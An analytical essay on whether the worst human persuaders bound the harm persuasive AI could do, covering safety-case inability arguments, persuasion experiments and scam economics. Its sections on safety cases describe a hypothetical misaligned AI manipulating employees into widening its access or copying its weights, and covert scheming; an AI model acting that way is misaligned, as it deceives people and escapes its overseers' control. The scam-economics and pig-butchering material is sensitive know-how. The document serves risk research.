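# The limits of a single human persuader, and what changes when AI lacks them

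## Four limits on a human persuader, and why they matter for AI

A persuader is a person or AI system that tries to change what others believe or do by communicating with them. Preachers, party leaders, recruiters and confidence tricksters are all persuaders. Most do little damage, but a few have talked followers into mass suicide, taken the savings of thousands of families or led countries into war. Can we judge how much harm a persuasive AI system could do from the harm done by the worst human persuaders?

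People who shrug off most speeches, adverts and sermons will presumably shrug off most of what a machine tells them too. But human persuaders have also had limited time, held only one conversation at a time, needed other people to carry their message further, and eventually died. An AI model is software, so it can talk to many people at once, its owner can copy it, and it does not grow old. The modest results of most human persuaders may therefore reflect how hard people are to persuade, or only the limits on what one person can do.

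### Inability arguments, and how persuasion gets around them

The question matters in practice because AI developers already argue from what their systems cannot do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of reasoning an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to do serious damage in the setting where its developer means to use it. The simplest argument to include in one is an inability argument, which is the claim that the system could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. The paper contrasts this with arguments that safeguards would stop the system, that it would not want to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. It requires an inability argument to hold even if the system is on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

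To build such an argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies by which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, a safe test that the system would pass if it were capable of the real thing. Developers then train the system on demonstrations of the task, in case ordinary prompting does not bring out all its abilities. The argument holds if the system still fails and the developers can show that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the catastrophe is an AI system that acquires destructive power by itself, the strategy is to earn money and replicate across the internet, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework.

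Much depends on the list of strategies. Clymer and colleagues admit that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", and ask only that the team be about as good at finding them as the system and its users are. Their illustrative list includes a bioweapon recipe, self-replication and a break-in over the network to steal another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but no strategy in which the system persuades someone to act for it.

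That omission matters because software without a body can still get small physical jobs done by paying people to do them. In February 2026 Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for work in the physical world. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. It is unclear how often this happens. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 publicly visible bounties on a day when the site's homepage showed 12,049. A single bounty can offer places to several workers, which may explain the difference. Humans can also use the site's web interface, so some of the bounties may not come from agents.

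An AI system would need persuasion when it has no money or when people would refuse to do the job for money. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) examined the case of an AI company whose own system pursues goals the company did not intend. Such a system might persuade an employee to widen its access or copy its weights to an outside server. At the time, they thought current systems probably could not carry out an advanced attack of this kind, so a developer could still rely on an inability argument. As an example of sufficient evidence, they suggested 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a set of manipulation tests.

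That standard would be strict for one human manipulator, but it is loose for a system that can try again and again. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a thousand of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since colleagues warn each other and one exposed attempt may end the rest. Still, the calculation is a reason to count conversations as well as measure skill. Dassanayake and colleagues themselves say that one of AI's advantages is that it can keep going without fatigue, over long periods and with many different employees.

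Inability arguments are still in use, though people in the field expect them to stop working eventually. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones mostly would not, as capabilities grow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of the whole approach, describes the AI Security Institute, a British government body, as building directly on Clymer and colleagues' framework. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses the framework's ordering of arguments, but criticises an inability argument that names a missing ability without proving that every path to harm requires it.

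At least one published inability argument already relies on what humans have been able to do. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Part of the reasoning was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) judged this to be an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. They objected that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale than employees, make the same mistakes in many places at once, and can produce more work than people can check. The same objection applies when AI systems are compared with human persuaders.

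### Four limits and three properties

A human persuader's hours are limited by sleep and by throughput, which is how much they can say in a given time within one conversation. Their concurrency, the number of conversations they can hold at once, is limited to one. They can get around this by broadcasting one message to many people who cannot answer, but they then give up dialogue, in which the persuader responds to what the other person says. A leader who wants both wide reach and dialogue needs lieutenants, human followers who carry the message or orders to others and who have views and ambitions of their own. Finally, death ends the career of even the most successful leader, whatever the followers do afterwards.

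AI systems have three properties that counter these limits. Parallelism lets a system hold many conversations at once. Copyability means that adding another speaker costs only the hardware to run it. Persistence lets a system continue for as long as somebody, or the system itself, keeps it running.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) made most of these points early. Sotala noted that a human needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, while a digital mind can be copied as fast as the hardware allows. By the paper's rough estimate, a single mind could make about 12,000 copies of itself if it could hijack only as many computers as the best malware authors of the day (perhaps 350,000), personal computers became a hundred times as powerful, and running the mind took 10^13 operations per second. Twelve years later, Clymer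 and colleagues could mention OpenAI's "millions of GPT-4 instances" as an everyday example, with no hijacking involved. GPT-4 was far weaker than the minds Sotala had imagined, but the number of speakers matters for persuasion even when each speaker is unremarkable.

Sotala's paper had little to do with persuasion, so it fits these four limits loosely in places. Sotala used "parallel power" mainly to mean that one mind could follow more trains of thought at once. The ability to hold many conversations at once comes from copying. The paper has no separate heading for persistence, which also follows from copying, because a purpose shared by many copies survives the deletion of any one of them. Sotala's argument about co-operation is more relevant to lieutenants. It holds that copies with a single goal and no self-interest could co-operate perfectly, whereas human organisations tend to lose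 efficiency as they grow, and smaller groups inside them hijack their goals. All of this was conditional, since copying depends on having enough hardware, and perfect co-operation on being able to build minds in a particular way.

### What each limit holds down

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the limits apart:

**total influence = people reached × contacts per person × effect per contact × share of the effect that lasts**

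| Limit on a human persuader | What it caps | AI property that loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite hours | People reached × contacts per person, because every conversation uses up time; also effect per contact, where saying more would persuade more | Parallelism, persistence |
| One conversation at a time | People reached through dialogue | Parallelism |
| Dependence on lieutenants | Effect per contact, as measured by what the leader wanted | Copyability |
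| Death | Years in which contacts can happen, and the share of the effect that lasts, since nobody returns to renew it | Persistence |

Lieutenants multiply the number of people a leader can reach, but they impose another limit, called control loss. This is the share of the leader's intention that is lost each time it passes through another person.

To see how the factors trade off, suppose an organiser talks to 1,000 people five times each. Each talk moves the listener one point on a 100-point scale of agreement, and half of that movement lasts, for a total of 2,500 points across all listeners. A radio speech reaches ten million people once and moves each of them a hundredth of a point, and a tenth of that lasts, for a total of 10,000 points. Software that held five talks with each of the ten million radio listeners, with the same lasting effect per talk as the organiser's, would total 25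 million points. These numbers are invented.

It would get them only if ten million people were each willing to sit through five talks. Audience attention, the time and interest that people are willing to give a persuader, also limits contacts per person, and none of the three AI properties increases it. Effect per contact also depends on skill, where AI may have a separate advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. The formula is only bookkeeping and doesn't model how minds change. It counts a fifth talk as being as effective as the first, and it leaves out rival persuaders and whatever listeners say to each other afterwards.

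Total influence is also different from harm, which depends on who is influenced and what they end up doing. Making ten million people like a brand of soap slightly more would do little harm. Rasputin, the faith healer at the last Russian court, had power mostly because one family trusted him, and that family ruled an empire. An AI system that won over a single engineer with access to its weights would score close to zero on the formula but could still do serious harm.

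### Two answers

We need three ideas to judge whether the human record is a guide to AI, and a bakery can illustrate them. Suppose a baker wants to know how many loaves the shop might sell next Saturday. Past Saturdays are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely or how bad a new case is. The few very busy Saturdays before Christmas are the tail, the rare, most extreme outcomes. The shop's one oven sets a ceiling of, say, 400 loaves. A ceiling is a level that no case in the record could exceed because of a physical or human limit.

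Now suppose the baker buys nine more ovens. If the shop sold out at 400 loaves on its best days, the old sales figures are almost no help in guessing how many it could sell with ten ovens. If it never sold more than 250 and threw the rest away, the new ovens won't change sales, and the old figures are as useful as before.

For persuaders, the tail is the handful who did the most harm. One of two answers about how AI affects that tail is that AI persuaders aren't comparable to past human ones. Even the worst leaders worked under the four limits, and each way around them had a drawback. A leader giving a radio speech cannot answer a listener's doubts, and a party official may garble the message or use it for private ends. No human has ever held a personal, continuing conversation with every member of a nation. If those limits held the harm down, past cases can't show how much harm a persuader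 without them could do.

The rival answer is that AI creates no new kind of outcome. It only makes the worst known outcomes more likely, perhaps much more likely, because more people could afford the means to attempt them. A dictator with a party, a police force and a national radio service already reached nearly everybody in the country, so the limits of one body may hardly have mattered to him. On this view, the hostility of rivals, the indifference of most listeners and the need for a crisis to exploit held such people back, and AI leaves all three in place. The two answers could each be right about a different limit, which is a reason to examine the limits separately.

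The comparison between human and AI persuaders would fail even if an AI were only about as persuasive as the most charismatic leaders in history, provided it ran in very many copies, each tailoring its words to one listener and all pursuing the same goal. Debates about "superpersuasion", persuasion beyond anything that humans have managed, often get stuck on whether some string of words could make a person do anything at all. There is little reason to believe that such words exist, and the argument doesn't depend on them. Religious texts and manifestos have moved great numbers of people with hardly any tailoring, so it seems natural to expect more from a version that adapts to its reader and replies.

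There are decent arguments against it. Such a system would need access to many people, and whoever controls that access could cut it off. Advertisers, churches and political movements already divide their audiences into types, and people may not differ enough for messages tailored to individuals to work much better than messages tailored to a hundred types. The most serious objection seems to be that charisma may depend more on the situation than on the person. Rasputin's hold on the imperial couple rested on their belief that he could help their haemophiliac son, and it is hard to imagine him doing as well with parents whose child was healthy. If great persuaders mostly succeed because they find an audience already waiting for them, then most of a thousand copies of one such persuader would find no audience.

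The objection about access looks the weakest because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The objection about charisma can be partly answered. Lenin spent years in exile before a war gave him his opportunity, and a human agitator can wait in only one place at a time, whereas copies of an AI could wait in thousands of places and focus on wherever a crisis came. Luck would then matter less, but the people in the crisis would still have to want to listen to a machine.

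## The hours and words one person has

Throughput and concurrency are separate limits, although both come from the shortage of hours. Someone who learns to type faster still talks to one person at a time. A law that forced chatbots to write slowly would remove their throughput advantage, but their operators could still run many copies at once.

The best evidence on throughput comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested both whether AI was more persuasive than expert humans and why it was. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data. They released the results in June 2026 and a revised version that November.

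### Five groups of human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then randomly assigned them a human or an AI persuader for a typed conversation, and they rated the position again afterwards. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human or AI. Half of the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so an effect of 5 points means that people ended up agreeing 5 points more, on average, than the control group.

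The weakest human persuaders were random laypeople from Prolific, a website where people do surveys and small tasks for pay. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the best tenth, the "selected laypeople". The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research each. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After some coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for a second experiment.

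Six models served as the AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to persuade mainly by giving information, because earlier research had found that this worked best.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
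| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows compare each group with AI's average effect across all three experiments, about 12.9 points. The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching.

AI led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who agreed less at the start, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Most of the change faded over the following months, whether the persuader was AI or human.

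Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. That seems fair for typed conversations between strangers. But the participants had signed up for paid research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor, might also do better.

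### Slowing the AI down

The coaching tested whether AI's lead came from technique that people could learn. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval -0.5 to 2.5).

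The researchers then tried the opposite and handicapped the AI. In the first experiment, an elite debater's reply had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute. An AI reply had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. For the second experiment, they added a slowed AI that aimed for 51 words per reply and waited a random time, averaging about 92 seconds, before sending it.

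Controlling the length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of conversations already finished, then the length to ask for in the remaining conversations is

**(E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

Suppose the target is 50 words per message and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The formula gives (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40, so the researchers would ask for 40 words per message from then on. This method matches the average length but lets individual messages vary. The slowed AI averaged 55 words, close to what the debaters had written.

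The full-speed AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points and the slowed AI by 4.2 points. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from -1.7 to 1.6.

Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, we can be fairly confident that the handicap caused the drop. But length and delay changed together, so we don't know which mattered, or how an AI that sent short replies instantly would have done. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the humans were sped up. The chat software blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in a prepared answer.

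The humans were slow partly because they had to type. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, and a computer voice can't go much faster if the listener is to follow it. AI's advantage in throughput may therefore be much smaller in speech. The study did not test speech, where rapport and the speaker's standing may also matter more than they do in text. Using AI by voice is already common. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, although that figure includes people who only dictate.

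Even in text, how many words a person takes in depends on reading speed as well as writing speed. A model can produce 294 words in a second, but most people need over a minute to read them, so a model that wrote even faster would not get more words read.

The slowed AI also did as well as the best group of humans in the study. An operator who gave up all of the AI's speed advantage would still have a persuader roughly as good as a coached international debater, and could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

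### Why more words might persuade more

The most likely explanation is that longer replies contain more claims. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. After adjusting for claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

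The participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI slowed down, people rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell only about half as much.

The claims did not need to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, with an R² of 0.75. Making claims is presumably easier without checking them, so dishonest persuaders, whether human or AI, may have an advantage.

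The human persuaders were free to choose their approach, and in 71% of human conversations they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This is evidence against the explanation that the debaters lost because machines are better suited to arguing with facts and people to using stories and sympathy.

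The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* described an earlier experiment with a similar result. Among nearly 77,000 British participants, the amount of information mattered more than personalisation or psychological tricks. If tailoring adds little, an AI that gives everyone the same long list of facts would persuade nearly as well as one that adapts to each listener.

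However, nobody has shown that making more claims is what changes people's minds. The researchers did not assign persuaders to make more or fewer claims at a fixed length, and 13 group averages can be correlated for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it.

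One comparison in the study also suggests that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the debaters. So the debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, or to have had some other strength that made up for making fewer. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their statistical model, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07).

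If claims do matter, each additional one matters less. The study's model uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling is associated with about the same gain in persuasion. The full-speed AI made roughly three times as many claims as the slowed one (37 versus 12) and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Tripling the number again would mean more than 110 claims in 15 minutes, and few people would read them all.

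### How much individual persuaders differ

To check whether the averages hid a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. Returning debaters have two estimates, one from before coaching and one from after, which brings the total to 318. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

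Each person held few conversations, from about 8 for a random layperson to about 25 for a coached debater, so luck could make an ordinary persuader look exceptional. To correct for this, the main method pulls each person's estimated persuasiveness towards their group's average. Without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

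People within the same group hardly differed. The standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points, so if the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of people were within a point and a half of their group's average. The researchers couldn't detect any spread among the elite debaters before coaching.

If a world-class debater is only a few points more persuasive than a random crowd worker, then the most harmful leaders in history, who moved millions of people, probably owed their influence more to their circumstances, their organisation or the size of their audience than to skill in conversation. That supports the view that charisma depends heavily on the situation. It would also mean that copying one exceptional talker achieves little more than copying an ordinary one.

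But the experiment removed most of what people usually mean by charisma. Participants could not see or hear the persuader, knew nothing of the persuader's reputation, and spent a quarter of an hour in the conversation. A cult leader, by contrast, may have months with a recruit, in the company of other believers.

The sample of 275 people is also too small to show much about exceptionally persuasive people. The researchers estimated that a new human persuader drawn from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. That estimate depends on the assumption that persuasive ability follows a bell curve, on which extreme cases are very rare, and the sample is too small to check whether the curve holds far from the average. If one person in ten million were exceptionally persuasive, a study of this size would almost certainly miss them.

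### Asking for money

People can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment asked them for money. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

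Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave were also more generous. (Clark's newsletter has a lead of 10.8 pence for AI, from the June version of the paper. The revised lead is 14.7.)

This makes it harder to dismiss the other results as politeness from survey participants. It doesn't show that throughput was the reason, because the fourth experiment had no slowed AI. Members of the same team had found in earlier work that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so they gave the AI different instructions this time. The stakes were also low. Participants were giving away a pound they had just received, which is very different from making a large donation or changing a vote. The canvassers also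 had to type, though they had presumably raised most of that £824,297 by other means.

### How many conversations fit into a working life

A person can hold only so many conversations at once, and this limit interfered with the experiments. Participants whom the software assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation, because a human had to be free to take it.

Someone who did nothing at work but hold 14-minute conversations, 8 hours a day, would have about 34 a day. Over 40 years of 250 working days each, that comes to about 343,000. Nobody gets close to this in practice. The canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, or 3% of the maximum. Some of them still have years of work ahead, and canvassers presumably spend much of their day finding people willing to talk.

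ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In December, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) put the number at more than 1.2 billion. If one user in a thousand had a single 14-minute conversation with a persuasive purpose, that would make 1.2 million conversations in a week, which would take one person three and a half working lives to hold.

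The average number of conversations under way at once equals the number that start each minute multiplied by their average length in minutes. If 1.2 million conversations were spread evenly over a week, 119 would start each minute, and about 1,700 would be under way at any moment.

These figures measure only capacity, and they would be the same if none of the 1.2 million listeners were persuaded. The calculation also depends on the listeners agreeing to talk, and somebody who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet might close the window at the first sign of a political argument.

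An organisation can also get around the limit by hiring. Holding 1.2 million such conversations would take about 7,000 people, each talking for 40 hours a week, and a large political party or church could conceivably find that many. So the limit on concurrent conversations constrains one person much more than a movement. But the movement's leader would have to find the 7,000 people, train them and trust them to say the right thing.

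Fatigue seems to matter less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that their human persuaders got worse over successive conversations. But the sessions ran in windows of four hours a day, and each canvasser in the third experiment held only about 50 conversations, so the result is weak evidence about someone who holds a thousand in a year. Even a person who never tired and talked day and night for 40 years would get through only about 1.5 million conversations, not much more than our small fraction of ChatGPT users would have in a single week. Working without rest multiplies a persuader's capacity by only four or five, whereas an operator can run as many copies of an AI as it can afford.

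### Remembering each listener

Some of the most damaging kinds of persuasion take much longer than the conversations with strangers described so far, and they depend on a relationship. A con artist has to remember what he told each victim last week, and a cult recruiter needs to know which recruits have quarrelled with their parents. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, a 2025 paper, lists time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability as limits on how many relationships a person can keep up. The paper is about friends and family, but a persuader who relies on winning people's trust needs the same four things.

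In the 1990s, the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that humans can maintain about 150 stable relationships, which is the best-known estimate of the limit. Among primates, species with a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar fitted a line to this pattern and used it to predict the group size for humans.

Measurements of real social networks are close to this number. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) collected figures from Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, phone records and email, among other sources. The averages ranged from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. People's Christmas cards reached an average of 153.5 others, in a sample of only 43.

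The critics mostly attack the primate data. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021) points out that several later studies found no significant link between brain size and group size, and that most replication attempts used the same brain measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Whatever you want* (2019) showed how much such results depend on which other variables are included in the analysis. The link between brain size and the number of males in a group could be significant (p = 0.039) or not (p = 0.780), while the link with the number of females stayed significant in every combination reported.

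Defenders of the estimate also allow for error. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025) gives it as about 150, "± some error variance", without saying how large the error might be. The measured networks seem like better evidence than the primate data, since they count actual human relationships. But they vary a lot, and a Christmas card list includes people the sender hasn't spoken to for years. The number of people who would trust someone with their savings is presumably much smaller.

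Whether the limit is 50, 150 or 500, it's tiny next to the 343,000 strangers the same person could talk to in a working life. A human persuader has to divide their time between many brief conversations and a few deep relationships. Leaders partly escape this tradeoff because the relationship can be one-sided. A follower may feel close to a preacher who doesn't know the follower's name. But that preacher can't use the follower's particular fears or notice that the follower has begun to doubt.

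An AI system can keep a written record of each listener and read it before every reply, so having many listeners doesn't strain its memory the way it strains a person's. OpenAI's "dots", which Mediasat describes as always-on AI agents, can already connect to a user's email and calendar and point out changes the user may have missed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI uses them to persuade anyone, but an agent with that access would have more information about a listener's week than most of the listener's friends do.

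These experiments can't settle whether people would trust such a system as they trust a friend, because all the persuaders were strangers. Someone who forms a new opinion while talking to a chatbot will also often mention it to a husband, a colleague or a sister, who may talk them out of it.

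## How the cost of a conversation decides who is targeted

A person can hold at most 343,000 short conversations in a working life, so persuaders have to choose whom to talk to. They will leave alone anyone who looks like a poor prospect, even someone a long enough conversation would have won over, which means their limited time protects some people much more than others.

### Why scam emails look like scams

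The clearest model of this choice comes from research on fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tried to explain why emails offering strangers a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, even though "Nigerian scam" was already a byword for fraud. On a website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named some other West African country. The scammers were already inventing corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes, so they could presumably have chosen a less suspicious country.

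Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurdity helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that a person has to conduct. The worst outcome for the scammer is someone who writes back for weeks and then realises it's a scam. An outlandish email puts such people off before the scammer spends any time on them. A more believable one would bring in more replies, and even more victims, but less profit, because most of the extra work would go into people who back out.

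Suppose p is the chance that a person ends up paying, V is the amount they would pay, and C is the cost of the conversation. The person is worth pursuing if

**p × V > C**

Herley states the same condition in terms of the net gain, V − C. If C were zero, anyone with the slightest chance of paying would be worth pursuing, which is roughly why spammers email everybody. C can also include lost opportunities. An unpaid recruiter who talks to one person gives up the chance to talk to someone more promising.

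In this invented example, a scammer in a city of a million people can take $2,000 from each victim, and each conversation costs $100 in human labour or $1 with AI.

| People | Chance of paying | Expected takings per conversation | Worth pursuing at $100? | Worth pursuing at $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $200 | Yes | Yes |
| 9,000 | 1% | $20 | No | Yes |
| 90,000 | 0.1% | $2 | No | Yes |
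| 900,000 | 0.01% | $0.20 | No | No |

At $100 per conversation, the scammer talks to 1,000 people and finds 100 victims. At $1 per conversation, the scammer talks to 100,000 people and finds 280. The conversations cost $100,000 in total either way, but the profit rises from $100,000 to $460,000.

Real scammers have to guess who would pay from imperfect signs, such as who answers a ridiculous email. Herley showed that wrong guesses matter more as victims become rarer. In one example, the net gain from a successful scam is nine times the cost of a failed one, and the scammer can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, it makes sense to pursue 82% of the people who would, but if only one in a hundred would pay, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore means about 24 times fewer actual ones.

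A low cost per conversation also makes a scammer less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. Herley imagined a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. This scammer has about a 60% chance of spending the whole budget without finding a victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim would be practically zero.

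The paper is a theoretical argument and includes no interviews with scammers, who may have other reasons for mentioning Nigeria. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post that borrows Herley's title, objects that victims aren't simply gullible. It argues that a pitch can exploit a particular bias, and that victims then feel confident they can handle the situation despite warnings. If that's right, who is a good prospect depends partly on the pitch, so a persuader who can change the pitch mid-conversation has more potential victims than any single email does.

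*LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, made a similar prediction about AI. It argued that labour limited scams, that chatbots would remove this limit, and that a subtle and flexible scammer could fool far more people than one posing as a Nigerian prince.

### Who does the talking in a scam compound

Romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, is a fraud in which the scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks before steering them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking.

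Their accounts fit Herley's model well. Workers had to find out a target's job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations. Their team then dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept having doubts.

Most of the labour goes into talking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made contact with victims and built trust, mostly using scripts. The other 13% ran the operation, laundered the money and took over each victim when it was time to extract payment. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

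From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. In a few trials, one worker used it to handle several victims at once. But no insider described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. A syndicate that holds its workers captive already pays very little for each conversation, so it would save less by using AI. The researchers expect falling prices and police pressure on the compounds to change this.

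They also tested whether AI could build the trust that a scam requires. For a week, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007).

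The experiment had so few volunteers that the size of the gap is very uncertain. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so the volunteers may have just preferred one of the apps. Real scammers also have months of practice and far stronger reasons to succeed. Because the researchers asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, the experiment can't show whether an AI could get strangers to start talking or keep them interested.

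The AI was instructed to write messages of 10 to 30 words, and it waited before replying to seem human, so it doesn't seem to have won by saying more. One volunteer called it "a very good listener". The advantage in throughput that mattered so much in arguments about British policy may matter less when the aim is to make a friend.

Even if AI did all the talking for free, the saving would be smaller than in the invented city. If all 300 workers in the Myanmar division cost the same, replacing the 87% would cut the wage bill to about an eighth. Senior staff presumably cost more, and they would need help if the number of victims grew. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reported that the researchers still expect a human to take over at the end, partly to avoid triggering the models' safeguards.

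Getting hold of the money is a separate cost. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that thieves with stolen bank passwords often need "money mules", people who accept a transfer that the bank can reverse and send the money on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so recruiting them limits the business more than stealing passwords does. Cheap conversation might help with recruiting, but it can't increase the number of transfers each mule can handle.

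Cheap conversation helps defenders too. In a 2012 paper, Herley suggested giving scammers plausible but worthless targets to waste their time. In August 2026, SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that a company called BeeSafe AI had done this with fake personas run by AI. The company had tracked more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average. But this only hurts scammers whose time is valuable. If the scammer is also an AI, even a week-long conversation costs each side almost nothing.

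### The price of a persuaded voter

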